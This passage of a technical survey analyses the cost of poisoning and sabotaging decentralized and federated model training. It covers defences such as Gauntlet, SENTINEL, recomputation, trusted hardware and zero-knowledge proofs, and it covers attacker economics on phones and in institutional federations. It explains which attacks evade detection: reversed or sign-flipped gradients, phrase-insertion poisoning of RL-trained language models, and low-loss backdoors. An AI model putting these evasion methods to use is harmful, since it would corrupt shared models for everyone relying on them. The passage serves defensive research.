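A good score does not prove that the worker did any training, since workers can read one another's updates and might copy one. Gauntlet therefore assigns each worker its own text and compares the update's score on that text with its score on text assigned to nobody in particular:

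μ ← γ·μ + (1 − γ) · sign(score on assigned text − score on unassigned text)

An honest update usually helps more on the text it was computed from than on other text, so μ rises above zero over time. A copied update has no such advantage, so its μ stays near zero. The worker's final score is its rating multiplied by μ, so a copier earns almost nothing however good the copied update is.

The validator also makes quicker checks on more workers. It checks that each worker's update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the worker's parameters with its own to see whether the worker's model is up to date. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so eight in a row reduce it to a tenth.

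The average includes updates from only the highest-scoring workers, up to 15 in the earlier run and 20 in Covenant-72B. Payment grows with the square of the score, which discourages Sybil attacks. If scores were proportional to computing power, one worker with ten chips would earn ten times as much as ten one-chip workers combined.

The Covenant run also rescaled updates using their median length, so that nobody could dominate the average with a huge vector. Limiting length would not be enough on its own. In the million-coordinate example, one update of normal length that pointed directly against the gradient would cancel about half the progress of 19 honest workers. The validator would detect such an update from its loss score, but only if it scored that update.

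### What an attacker must spend to stay accepted

On average, 24.4 workers submitted updates in each Covenant round and the validator accepted 16.9. It excluded about seven even though three of the 20 places were typically empty, so a shortage of places cannot explain most of the exclusions. Faults, copying and poor training all lead to exclusion, so the number excluded is not a count of attacks.

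An attacker's surest way to remain accepted is to train honestly, which takes C. Adding a harmful change to the 1.1 billion values in the compressed update takes about one 4.5-billionth of C. Gauntlet thus raises the attacker's computation from almost nothing to roughly C per round. Somewhat less than C might work, because μ depends only on which of the two scores is higher, and the published tests do not show how little training would be enough. Training less does lower a worker's rating, though. In a simulation by Lidin and colleagues, a worker that processed 800,000 tokens per round clearly outranked one that processed 400,000.

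A saboteur whose updates raise the loss also has to earn its place again after losing it. If that takes R rounds of honest training, and the validator accepts A false updates before the worker's score drops too far, each false update costs about

R · C / A

With illustrative values of R = 100 and A = 5, this is 20 C, or 53 chip-hours on Covenant's hardware. In the earlier run the validator scored five workers per round. At that rate, each of 24 workers would have a 21% chance of being scored in any round, so a false update could easily get through before the rating reflected it. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that Gauntlet may never detect some malicious behaviour. A backdoor is a likely example, because it hardly affects the loss on ordinary text. Their simulations covered a worker with extra data and one whose model had fallen behind, but no deliberate attacker.

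Compression makes it easier to compute an attack from other workers' updates. Twenty compressed updates total 40 GB instead of several terabytes, and ALIE's arithmetic falls to about one 54-millionth of C. But compression also restricts what the attacker can send. A Covenant update can change only one parameter in 64, so it cannot make ALIE's slight shift to every parameter in a single round.

An attacker who trains honestly to stay accepted uses the same amount of compute per hour when updates are less frequent. With 30 local steps per update, C is 30 times larger, but the worker sends a thirtieth as many updates. Less frequent updates do reduce the validator's work relative to the worker's. Scoring one worker takes up to four forward passes, two on each of two text samples. If each sample had 100,000 tokens, four passes would take 34% of C with one local step per update and 1.1% with 30.

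### Models split by layers

Each Covenant worker needed enough memory for the whole model. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each worker only a few consecutive layers, called a stage. A worker receives the previous stage's outputs, called activations, and passes its own to the next stage. In the backward pass, it sends the previous stage the gradients with respect to the activations it received. False activations distort the output of every later layer and can make honest workers in later stages look malicious.

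Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted machines called verifiers between the stages. Several workers run each stage on different data, and the verifier keeps a moving average of what they send. It compares each new signal with that average using four measures:

- the average absolute difference
- the squared distance after rescaling both signals
- the share of entries with opposite signs
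- the difference between the two distributions of values along random directions.

The verifier flags a signal if any measure is unusually far from its recent median. A worker is banned immediately for exceeding the limit a hundredfold, or after five smaller violations. Verifiers also tell later stages to ignore anomalies that an earlier stage caused.

The main tests used a language model with 600 million parameters, with 16 stages of eight workers each. Two of the eight workers in each attacked stage were malicious. The table gives F1 scores for detection and the final loss when the attackers falsified gradients. Without an attack, the loss was 3.82.

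| What the malicious worker sends | F1, false activations | F1, false gradients | Final loss, false gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 100% | 100% | 3.83 |
| Random values | 100% | 100% | 3.82 |
| Its values from 100 steps earlier | 94% | 100% | 3.83 |
| Honest values with added noise | 88% | 100% | 3.83 |
| Noise sized as in ALIE | 100% | 88% | 3.94 |
| Honest values reversed | 100% | 0% | 3.89 |
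| Honest values with 1% of signs flipped | 100% | 0% | 3.99 |

The first three attacks need almost no computation, and SENTINEL detected all of them. The two it missed completely start from an honest gradient, so the attacker has to compute that gradient before adding a few operations. At least in these tests, a worker could not skip the honest computation without being detected.

Across more than 75 attack setups, SENTINEL generally caught the attacks that did the most damage. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks it misses have little effect, and they prove that undetected errors can shift the result of training only in proportion to the detection threshold. But a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 is noticeably worse, because the model is then as uncertain about the next token as if it had 19% more equally likely options.

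Detection was less reliable on larger models. With 4 billion parameters and a mixture of activation attacks, SENTINEL's F1 score was 80%, and it missed almost a third of the attackers. With 1.2 billion parameters and three malicious workers in eight, it caught every worker that sent old activations, but only 37.5% of the workers it flagged were malicious. Malicious workers made up the same share of all workers, so SENTINEL must have flagged every honest worker too.

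SENTINEL also needs an honest majority in every stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that, if s stages have w randomly assigned workers each, this holds with probability 1 − ε for up to

s · (w/2 − √((w/2) · ln(s/ε)))

malicious workers. For 16 stages of eight workers and a probability of 99%, the result is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing for the main test setup. With 100 workers per stage, it covers attackers who make up as much as 31% of the total.

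The verifiers are cheap to run because they do only a few operations per number. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that on Amazon's cloud, a verifier costs $0.154 an hour and a worker for a 4-billion-parameter model costs $1.212. Having a second worker repeat everything instead would halve the training speed.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a larger open run that split the model by layers into seven stages. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, helped train the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. To limit strangers' access, the organiser, Pluralis, ran the first and last stages itself, and only its own machines computed the averages that keep copies of the same stage consistent.

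Agora also screens workers before they join. An admission service checks their memory, connection speed and identity, and whether they are running an unmodified copy of the software. The software check relies on evidence from a machine that Pluralis does not control, so it is weaker than one backed by trusted hardware. A newcomer with an outdated copy of its stage then follows the run for 400 steps and processes real data for another 100 before its parameters count towards the average. Avraham and colleagues introduced this delay to keep training stable, but it also means that each new identity takes more time and computation to establish. The delay does not prevent a newcomer from sending false activations, which it could do during those 100 steps.

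### Sending text instead of gradients

After pre-training, developers often improve language models with reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. When several participants train a model together this way, they exchange the answers as text, and each computes the gradients on its own machine. Honest participants therefore compute the harmful gradient from a malicious participant's text, so the attacker doesn't have to produce a plausible gradient.

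Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested this on models with 1.5 billion parameters, where one in four participants was malicious. The scoring program checked only the format and the final answer, but applied its score to every word. Correct solutions that included an irrelevant phrase therefore trained the honest participants' models to repeat the phrase. Within about 40 rounds, it appeared in nearly all their answers. False arithmetic spread to about 90% of the relevant answers, and an unwanted code library to more than half.

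Inserting a phrase into a solution that comes with the dataset takes practically no computation, and the attacker can skip both generating answers and training on them. An honest participant in a group of four generates a quarter of the answers, at two operations per parameter per token, and trains on all of them, at six operations, so generation is about 8% of its work. Another attack, which made the models more than twice as wordy, needed more computation. The attacker generated 80 answers per question, compared with 12 for honest training, and sent the longest of the best-scoring ones.

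The defences that Blagoev and colleagues tried also take much more computation than the simplest attacks. If all participants have the same model, they can run each answer through it and reject any that contains a token outside the model's 50 most likely at that position. This takes one forward pass, a third of the computation needed to train on the answer. The check stopped the inserted phrase and the code library, but not the false arithmetic, because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens even after "2+2=".

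A separate judge model with 14 billion parameters eventually stopped the false arithmetic too. Just reading an answer takes this judge about three times as much computation as training the small model on that answer. The judge also rejected a quarter of the good honest solutions in one test. Neither defence stopped the wordy answers.

### Repeating the work

Gauntlet and SENTINEL judge what a worker sends. A server can instead check whether the worker did the prescribed computation by repeating a random sample of it. If it repeats a share p of a worker's updates, choosing them secretly after they arrive, the chance of catching at least one of M false updates is

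1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

With p = 0.1, the server uses an average of 0.1 C per update for checking. It catches a single false update 10% of the time, at least one of ten false updates 65% of the time, and at least one of fifty 99.5% of the time. This can deter free riders if they have something to lose. A worker that gains G by skipping an update loses on average if the penalty for being caught exceeds 9G. A saboteur who needs only one false update may accept the 10% risk of being caught.

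Repeating a Covenant update would be awkward because the server would need everything the worker left out of earlier updates, a stored remainder with as many entries as the model. Gauntlet also encourages workers to use extra data or better settings, and an exact comparison would treat these improvements as cheating.

Dispute protocols reduce the server's share of the work. In Verde, which Arun and colleagues proposed in 2025, at least two workers run the same computation. If their results differ, a referee uses binary search to find the first step where they disagree, which takes about five comparisons for 30 local steps. The referee then finds the first differing operation within that step and repeats only that operation. The result is correct as long as one of the workers is honest, but the second worker's run takes another C.

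### Trusted hardware and rounding differences

Processors round after almost every operation, so two honest machines that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different totals. A server that tolerates these differences gives attackers some leeway, as in proof-of-learning. Verde avoids the problem by fixing the order of operations on all machines.

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, measured this leeway in a different setting, where a company must prove that it added the promised privacy noise during training. Ordinary graphics chips compute the gradients, and a trusted execution environment repeats a secret 10% of the steps. This environment is a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

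This slowed language-model training by only 4.4% to 14.9%, whereas running everything on the protected processor would have taken eight to nine times as long. Those percentages measure only the delay to training and exclude the work the protected processor does in the background. Because that processor is so slow, repeating a tenth of the steps would keep it busy for most of the training run.

Rounding differences were usually tiny, but a few honest steps differed by ten times as much as the rest. A tolerance wide enough for those steps would give a cheater the same allowance at every step. Ge and colleagues therefore repeat suspicious steps at higher precision and reject any that still differ by more than about 1% of the maximum allowed update length. They also keep a running total of the smaller differences and a count of the suspicious steps they accept, and abort training if either exceeds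 its limit.

They calculated a bound on the total deviation that could get through in a whole run, with a 5% chance of exceeding it. The bound was equivalent to 2.5 false updates of the greatest permitted length for an image classifier, 5.5 for the language model RoBERTa and 9.5 for GPT-2. Without the limits on accumulated deviations, a deviation of 1% of that length at every step could add up to 150 such updates over the longest runs, which had about 15,000 steps.

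To use this leeway, a worker still has to know the correct result to within about 1%, which normally means computing it, whereas the loose tolerance in proof-of-learning let forgers skip much of the work. With so little leeway, finding a damaging direction also takes a lot of computation by the 1/z² estimate, unless the worker can infer it from past models. Ge and colleagues did not test sabotage. Their simulated attackers wanted a more accurate model with less privacy noise, and forging up to 50 steps gained them little.

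Only recent graphics chips, such as the B200, offer full protection. Covenant's workers had these, but most of Agora's contributors would not. The approach also requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a worker prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing its data or model. Existing systems are far too slow for large training runs. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) cites an estimate that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, proving one worker's 20-minute Covenant round on the same chips would take about 19 years.

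One proposal is to prove only a sample of the work. During training, the developer publishes short fingerprints of the data, the model and the intermediate results. An auditor later picks steps at random, and the developer has to prove that those steps match the fingerprints. This would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because the chips would have to do their additions in a fixed order. Fixing the order would also remove the leeway for rounding differences in the steps the auditor checks.

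The estimate leaves out the work of producing the proofs, and the system does not exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a prototype to take about three years and list 13 open problems. Their design is also meant for data centres, where an auditor can monitor the traffic between machines. In an open network, the auditor would need similar access to equipment in strangers' homes and offices.

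Even a perfect proof of the computation does not show that the training data were harmless. Covenant's practice of assigning text to each worker would help, because an exact check could then confirm that the worker used the assigned text and did the computation correctly. The table compares the checks on the computation.

| Check | Extra cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 10% of updates | 0.1 C per update | A single false update, 90% of the time |
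| Two workers and a referee | At least C per update | False results on which all the workers agree |
| Trusted processor repeating 10% of steps | 4.4% to 14.9% more time | A single false step, 90% of the time, and small deviations within the rounding tolerance |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of sampled steps | An estimated 2% to 10%, plus the proofs | False steps outside the sample |

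## Devices, selection and deadlines in deployed federated learning

For an attacker on a federated system of phones, computation is usually a minor obstacle compared with getting into the training. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's first production system, in which the server picked a few hundred phones each round at random from those that were idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, and ignored late updates.

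One of its products was a next-word model for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. The model had 1.4 million parameters and trained for 3,000 rounds on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. If each user took part once, that makes 500 phones per round and 400 sentences per phone. At ten words per sentence, an honest update took roughly 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. If one phone in 10,000 had been malicious, the attacker would have sent 150 updates over the whole run. Acquiring the phones would have been much harder than computing the updates. Computing all 150 honestly would take about 5 × 10¹² operations, or five seconds on a machine that sustains 10¹² per second.

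### The price of a phone

*Back to the Drawing Board*, by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and two Google researchers, used the price of devices to criticise the research of its time. The leading attacks assumed that up to 25% of workers were malicious, and some defences assumed up to 50%. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% meant 250 million phones. At the paper's estimate of $25 each, the phones would cost $6.25 billion, and the attacker would still have to break into their software.

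The attacker could instead rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or hijack a popular app. It would have to avoid anti-malware services and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. The paper argues that anyone with that much access to people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider who could reach 10% or more of the devices would probably control the server as well.

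The paper estimated that attackers could realistically control at most 0.01% of workers if they break into devices and send arbitrary updates, or 0.1% if they only alter the training data, which is easier. Within these limits, attacks on three datasets lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point when the server used MultiKrum, the trimmed mean or a limit on the length of updates. The length limit takes hardly more arithmetic than averaging.

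The loss under plain averaging may be larger than the 2 points mentioned earlier. That figure comes from the paper's discussion of its experiments, but its summary gives a 10-point loss, from 83.4% to 73.4%, for what appears to be the same test. If one phone in 10,000 had been malicious in the Gboard run, about one round in 20 would have included an attacker. A single long enough update can ruin a plain average, so random selection does not remove the need to limit the length of updates.

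The price also depends on how many devices take part in training, which may be far fewer than the number that have the app. 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million. But Google's whole system had about 10 million active devices a day in 2019, and 0.01% of those would have cost $25,000.

### Fake workers and compromised ones

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compared the prices of two kinds of malicious worker. A compromised worker is a real participant's device that has the target app and genuine data on it. A fake worker is one that the attacker sets up without genuine data.

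They assume that controlling a device in a botnet costs $1, that 1% of those devices have the target app, and that the seller does not know which ones. To get 100 compromised workers, the attacker has to buy control of 10,000 devices for $10,000. It can get 100 fake workers for $100 by installing the app on any 100 devices. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from the 1% assumption. If half the devices already had the app, 100 compromised workers would cost $200. The prices exclude engineering and the work of evading security checks.

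Mozaffari and colleagues then designed a hybrid attack that trains an image generator on data from a few compromised workers and gives the synthetic data to fake workers. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with about 1,000 workers, 10% of them malicious, and 25 selected per round. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost under four aggregation rules. The purely fake workers used MPAF, which needs no data.

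| Malicious workers | Price | Median | Trimmed mean | MultiKrum | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 27 | 40 | 1 | 26 |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | $111 | 43 | 54 | 35 | 29 |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 43 | 56 | 48 | 34 |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 43 | 56 | 49 | 37 |

The $500 attack used extra computation to do almost as much damage as the $10,000 one. In each round, the attacker planned its update using the data of 25 fake workers. Each had about as many images as an honest worker, so this took about 25 C. The server selected 2.5 malicious workers per round on average, so the attacker used about 10 C per update sent, in addition to training the generator once. When the attacker skipped the generator and gave the fake workers copies of the stolen images, the loss under MultiKrum fell from 48 points to 6.5. The extra computation was clearly worthwhile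 here, unlike in the searches on ResNet-20.

The damage depends on the task. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, 378 fake workers cost the attacker $378 and lowered accuracy under median aggregation by only 2.5 points.

Fake workers also have to pass the server's checks, so Mouri and colleagues consider malware on genuine devices more realistic. Google's 2019 system used attestation, in which a phone proves that its hardware and software are genuine. Apple's system, described in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021), does the same. Attestation does not stop an attacker from buying real phones and feeding them false data, a problem that Bonawitz and colleagues mention but do not solve. At $25 each, 112 genuine phones would cost $2,800.

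### How often the server picks an attacker

Some attacks need several malicious workers in the same round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, calculated how many an attacker must control to rely on this. Suppose the server picks 10 of 100 workers per round, and the attack needs at least four of them to be malicious. If a share p of all workers is malicious and the picks are independent, the chance of getting at least four is

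1 − [(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ + 45p²(1 − p)⁸ + 120p³(1 − p)⁷]

where the terms in brackets are the chances of getting none, one, two and three. At p = 0.71, they add up to 0.87%, so the attack gets its four workers 99.1% of the time. At p = 0.70, the figure is 98.9%, so the attacker needs 71 workers to reach 99%. A real server picks ten different workers, which makes the picks slightly dependent, and the exact answer is then 69. With ten malicious workers, the server would pick four or more of them only about once in 120 rounds.

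Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attack lasting five consecutive rounds has a 0.001% chance, but this is the chance that the server picks one particular worker five times in a row. With ten malicious workers, the server picks at least one in 67% of rounds, and the chance that it picks at least one in each of five given rounds is 13%. Selection therefore hinders attacks that need several malicious workers in the same round much more than attacks that need only one per round.

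Selection in practice also favours some phones. *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) simulated training with a week of activity records from 136,000 phones. The most active 30% of devices did 81% of the computation, and more than 30% never took part. An attacker can keep its phones idle, plugged in and on Wi-Fi. If those phones took part as often as the most active 30%, each would have 2.7 times the influence of an average phone.

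### Backdoors under more realistic conditions

Chen and colleagues tested attacks on 100 simulated workers, of which between one and ten were malicious. The server picked 10 workers per round and used federated averaging with no defence. Training lasted 500 rounds for text and tabular data and 2,000 for images. In the more realistic of two settings, workers held different mixes of data, slow devices made fewer passes over their data, and workers with poor connections sometimes failed to deliver an update. Attackers could learn from one another's updates but not from honest workers' updates, and they could not enlarge the updates they sent.

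Success here means the average share of triggered inputs that the model got wrong in the way the attacker wanted, over the last tenth of training. In the idealised setting, several backdoors worked almost every time on many datasets. In the realistic one, the results varied widely:

- On hospital records, a backdoor triggered by rare inputs remained effective however many attackers there were, while three others did poorly.
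- On shopping records, a backdoor that splits its trigger among several workers succeeded at one number of attackers, but accuracy on ordinary records collapsed at the same point.
- On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, several backdoors still had high success rates.

Adding attackers did not always help. An attack that replaces the whole model did badly on both kinds of records, which is unsurprising because it normally works by enlarging its update.

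The software also includes ten untargeted attacks, among them ALIE, IPM and Min-Max, but Chen and colleagues left out those results as incomplete. Their conclusion that idealised tests exaggerate the danger therefore rests only on backdoor attacks. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of random selection, because the two settings differ in data, devices and connections.

Even this setting has only 100 workers, so the server would pick a lone malicious worker in about 50 of 500 rounds, giving it many chances to attack. A typical Gboard user probably took part about once, so the results are more relevant to a small federation than to a large phone network.

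### What a deadline does to computation

A round's deadline can make computation matter. Suppose the server allows D seconds, sending the model both ways takes t seconds, and the phone performs s operations per second. The phone then has time for

(D − t) · s / C

times the honest gradient cost. Take a deadline of 180 seconds, transfers of 30 seconds, an honest update of 10¹¹ operations and a phone that performs 10⁹ per second. Honest training takes 100 seconds, and the phone has time for 1.5 C. These figures are realistic for a small model. Google's keyboard rounds took two to three minutes, and Yang and colleagues found that most phones needed one to five minutes to train and under 30 seconds for transfers.

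The table shows when the update would arrive if the attacker used this phone, a phone ten times faster, or a server that performs 10¹³ operations per second. The times exclude transferring the model between phone and server.

| Attack | Computation | Slow phone | Fast phone | Server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the last model change | under 0.001 C | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| ALIE, estimated from one worker's data | about C | 130 s | 40 s | 30 s |
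| Alternating minimisation | about 2 C | 230 s | 50 s | 30 s |
| Min-Max, as timed with 25 workers | 2.6 C | 290 s | 56 s | 30 s |
| Search for poisoned images, 100 adjustments | about 300 C | 8.3 hours | 51 minutes | 33 s |

The slow phone can finish only the first two attacks before the deadline, while the fast one can finish all but the image search. An attacker who forwards the model to a rented server can finish any of them, so the deadline mainly restricts malware that has to compute the attack on the phone.

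It also restricts attackers who alter a phone's data without breaking into its software, because the phone itself still has to do the training. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, the strongest data poisoning on CIFAR-10 used 50,000 altered images per malicious worker, while an honest worker had about 50. Training on them would take about 1,000 C, or 28 hours on the slow phone. Training on 100 times the usual amount of data, which the paper treats as a more realistic limit, would still take almost three hours, and attacks at that limit had a negligible effect on robust aggregation rules.

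Attacks that need the other workers' updates may also miss the deadline. Google's server picked 30% more phones than it needed, to make up for the 6% to 10% that dropped out and to let it discard the slowest. To get 100 updates, it would pick 130 phones, and about 120 would finish. If the server closes the round at the hundredth update, an attacker who waits to see all 100 is too late. Acting on fewer updates would help, but the attacker would still need a way to read them, because they travel to the server encrypted. Chen and colleagues reject this kind of access as impractical for similar reasons.

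Deadlines can also help an attacker who does no training. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, 11.6% of selected devices failed to deliver an update, even with the deadline that gave the fastest training. If 10% of the selected workers were malicious and always delivered, they would supply 11.2% of the updates received.

Companies have since moved away from fixed rounds on phones. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reported that phones' limited memory and speed had become the main obstacle to training larger models. Meta built a system in which devices send updates whenever they finish, so an attacker who takes longer to compute each update can send fewer of them but isn't excluded.

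*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system for Gboard, in which phones encrypt their training examples and upload them before training begins. Protected processors on the server then compute all the gradients, which limits a malicious phone to data-realisable updates. Its owner can spend as long as they like preparing the data, but has to choose it without seeing how the model develops. The server can also use every device's data equally often, so keeping a phone permanently available no longer gives an attacker extra influence.

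### Cheap accounts, plain averages and large institutions

Google and Apple can check devices in ways that smaller operators may not be able to. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that a Sybil attack can be as simple as registering several accounts that send nearly identical updates. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that large numbers of fake workers could not get into Gboard or Siri, but expect applications built on third-party software to be more vulnerable. *Back to the Drawing Board* assumes adequate protection against fake accounts, and argues that a company without this protection should add it before using federated learning.

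Many operators also use plain averaging. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms and simulators, all of which offer federated averaging. Eleven have no listed protection against malicious workers. The other three offer Krum, and two of those also offer Bulyan. An operator can add its own defence, but privacy measures may interfere with it. Secure aggregation, which Google has used for Gboard, encrypts updates so that the server learns only their sum. The server then cannot compare individual updates, as Krum requires, or measure their lengths. Phones can shorten their own updates before encrypting them, but a malicious phone could skip that step.

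Hospitals use federated learning on medical records, and banks use it to detect fraud. A federation of such institutions has at most about 100 members, and the server uses all of them in every round, so random selection gives no protection. The members also have powerful computers and can easily meet deadlines.

Suppose ten banks train a model together and one of them holds 40% of the data. Federated averaging gives that bank 40% of the weight. If the other nine agree on an update g and the large bank sends −k·g, the average is

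0.6g − 0.4k·g

This average points the wrong way once k exceeds 1.5. Even if the server limits the attacking bank's update to the length of an honest one, the average shrinks to 0.2g, so training advances at a fifth of its normal speed. Giving every bank equal weight would reduce the attacker's share to 10%, but the model would learn less from the largest honest banks.

*Back to the Drawing Board* considers such attacks unlikely because the institutions are bound by contracts and have professionals maintaining their systems. An outsider would have to break in and remain undetected throughout training, which is harder than stealing data once. This argument is weaker for a member that wants to sabotage a competitor, because the member is already in the federation and doesn't need to break in or add devices. The main deterrent for such a member is the risk of being caught and sued.
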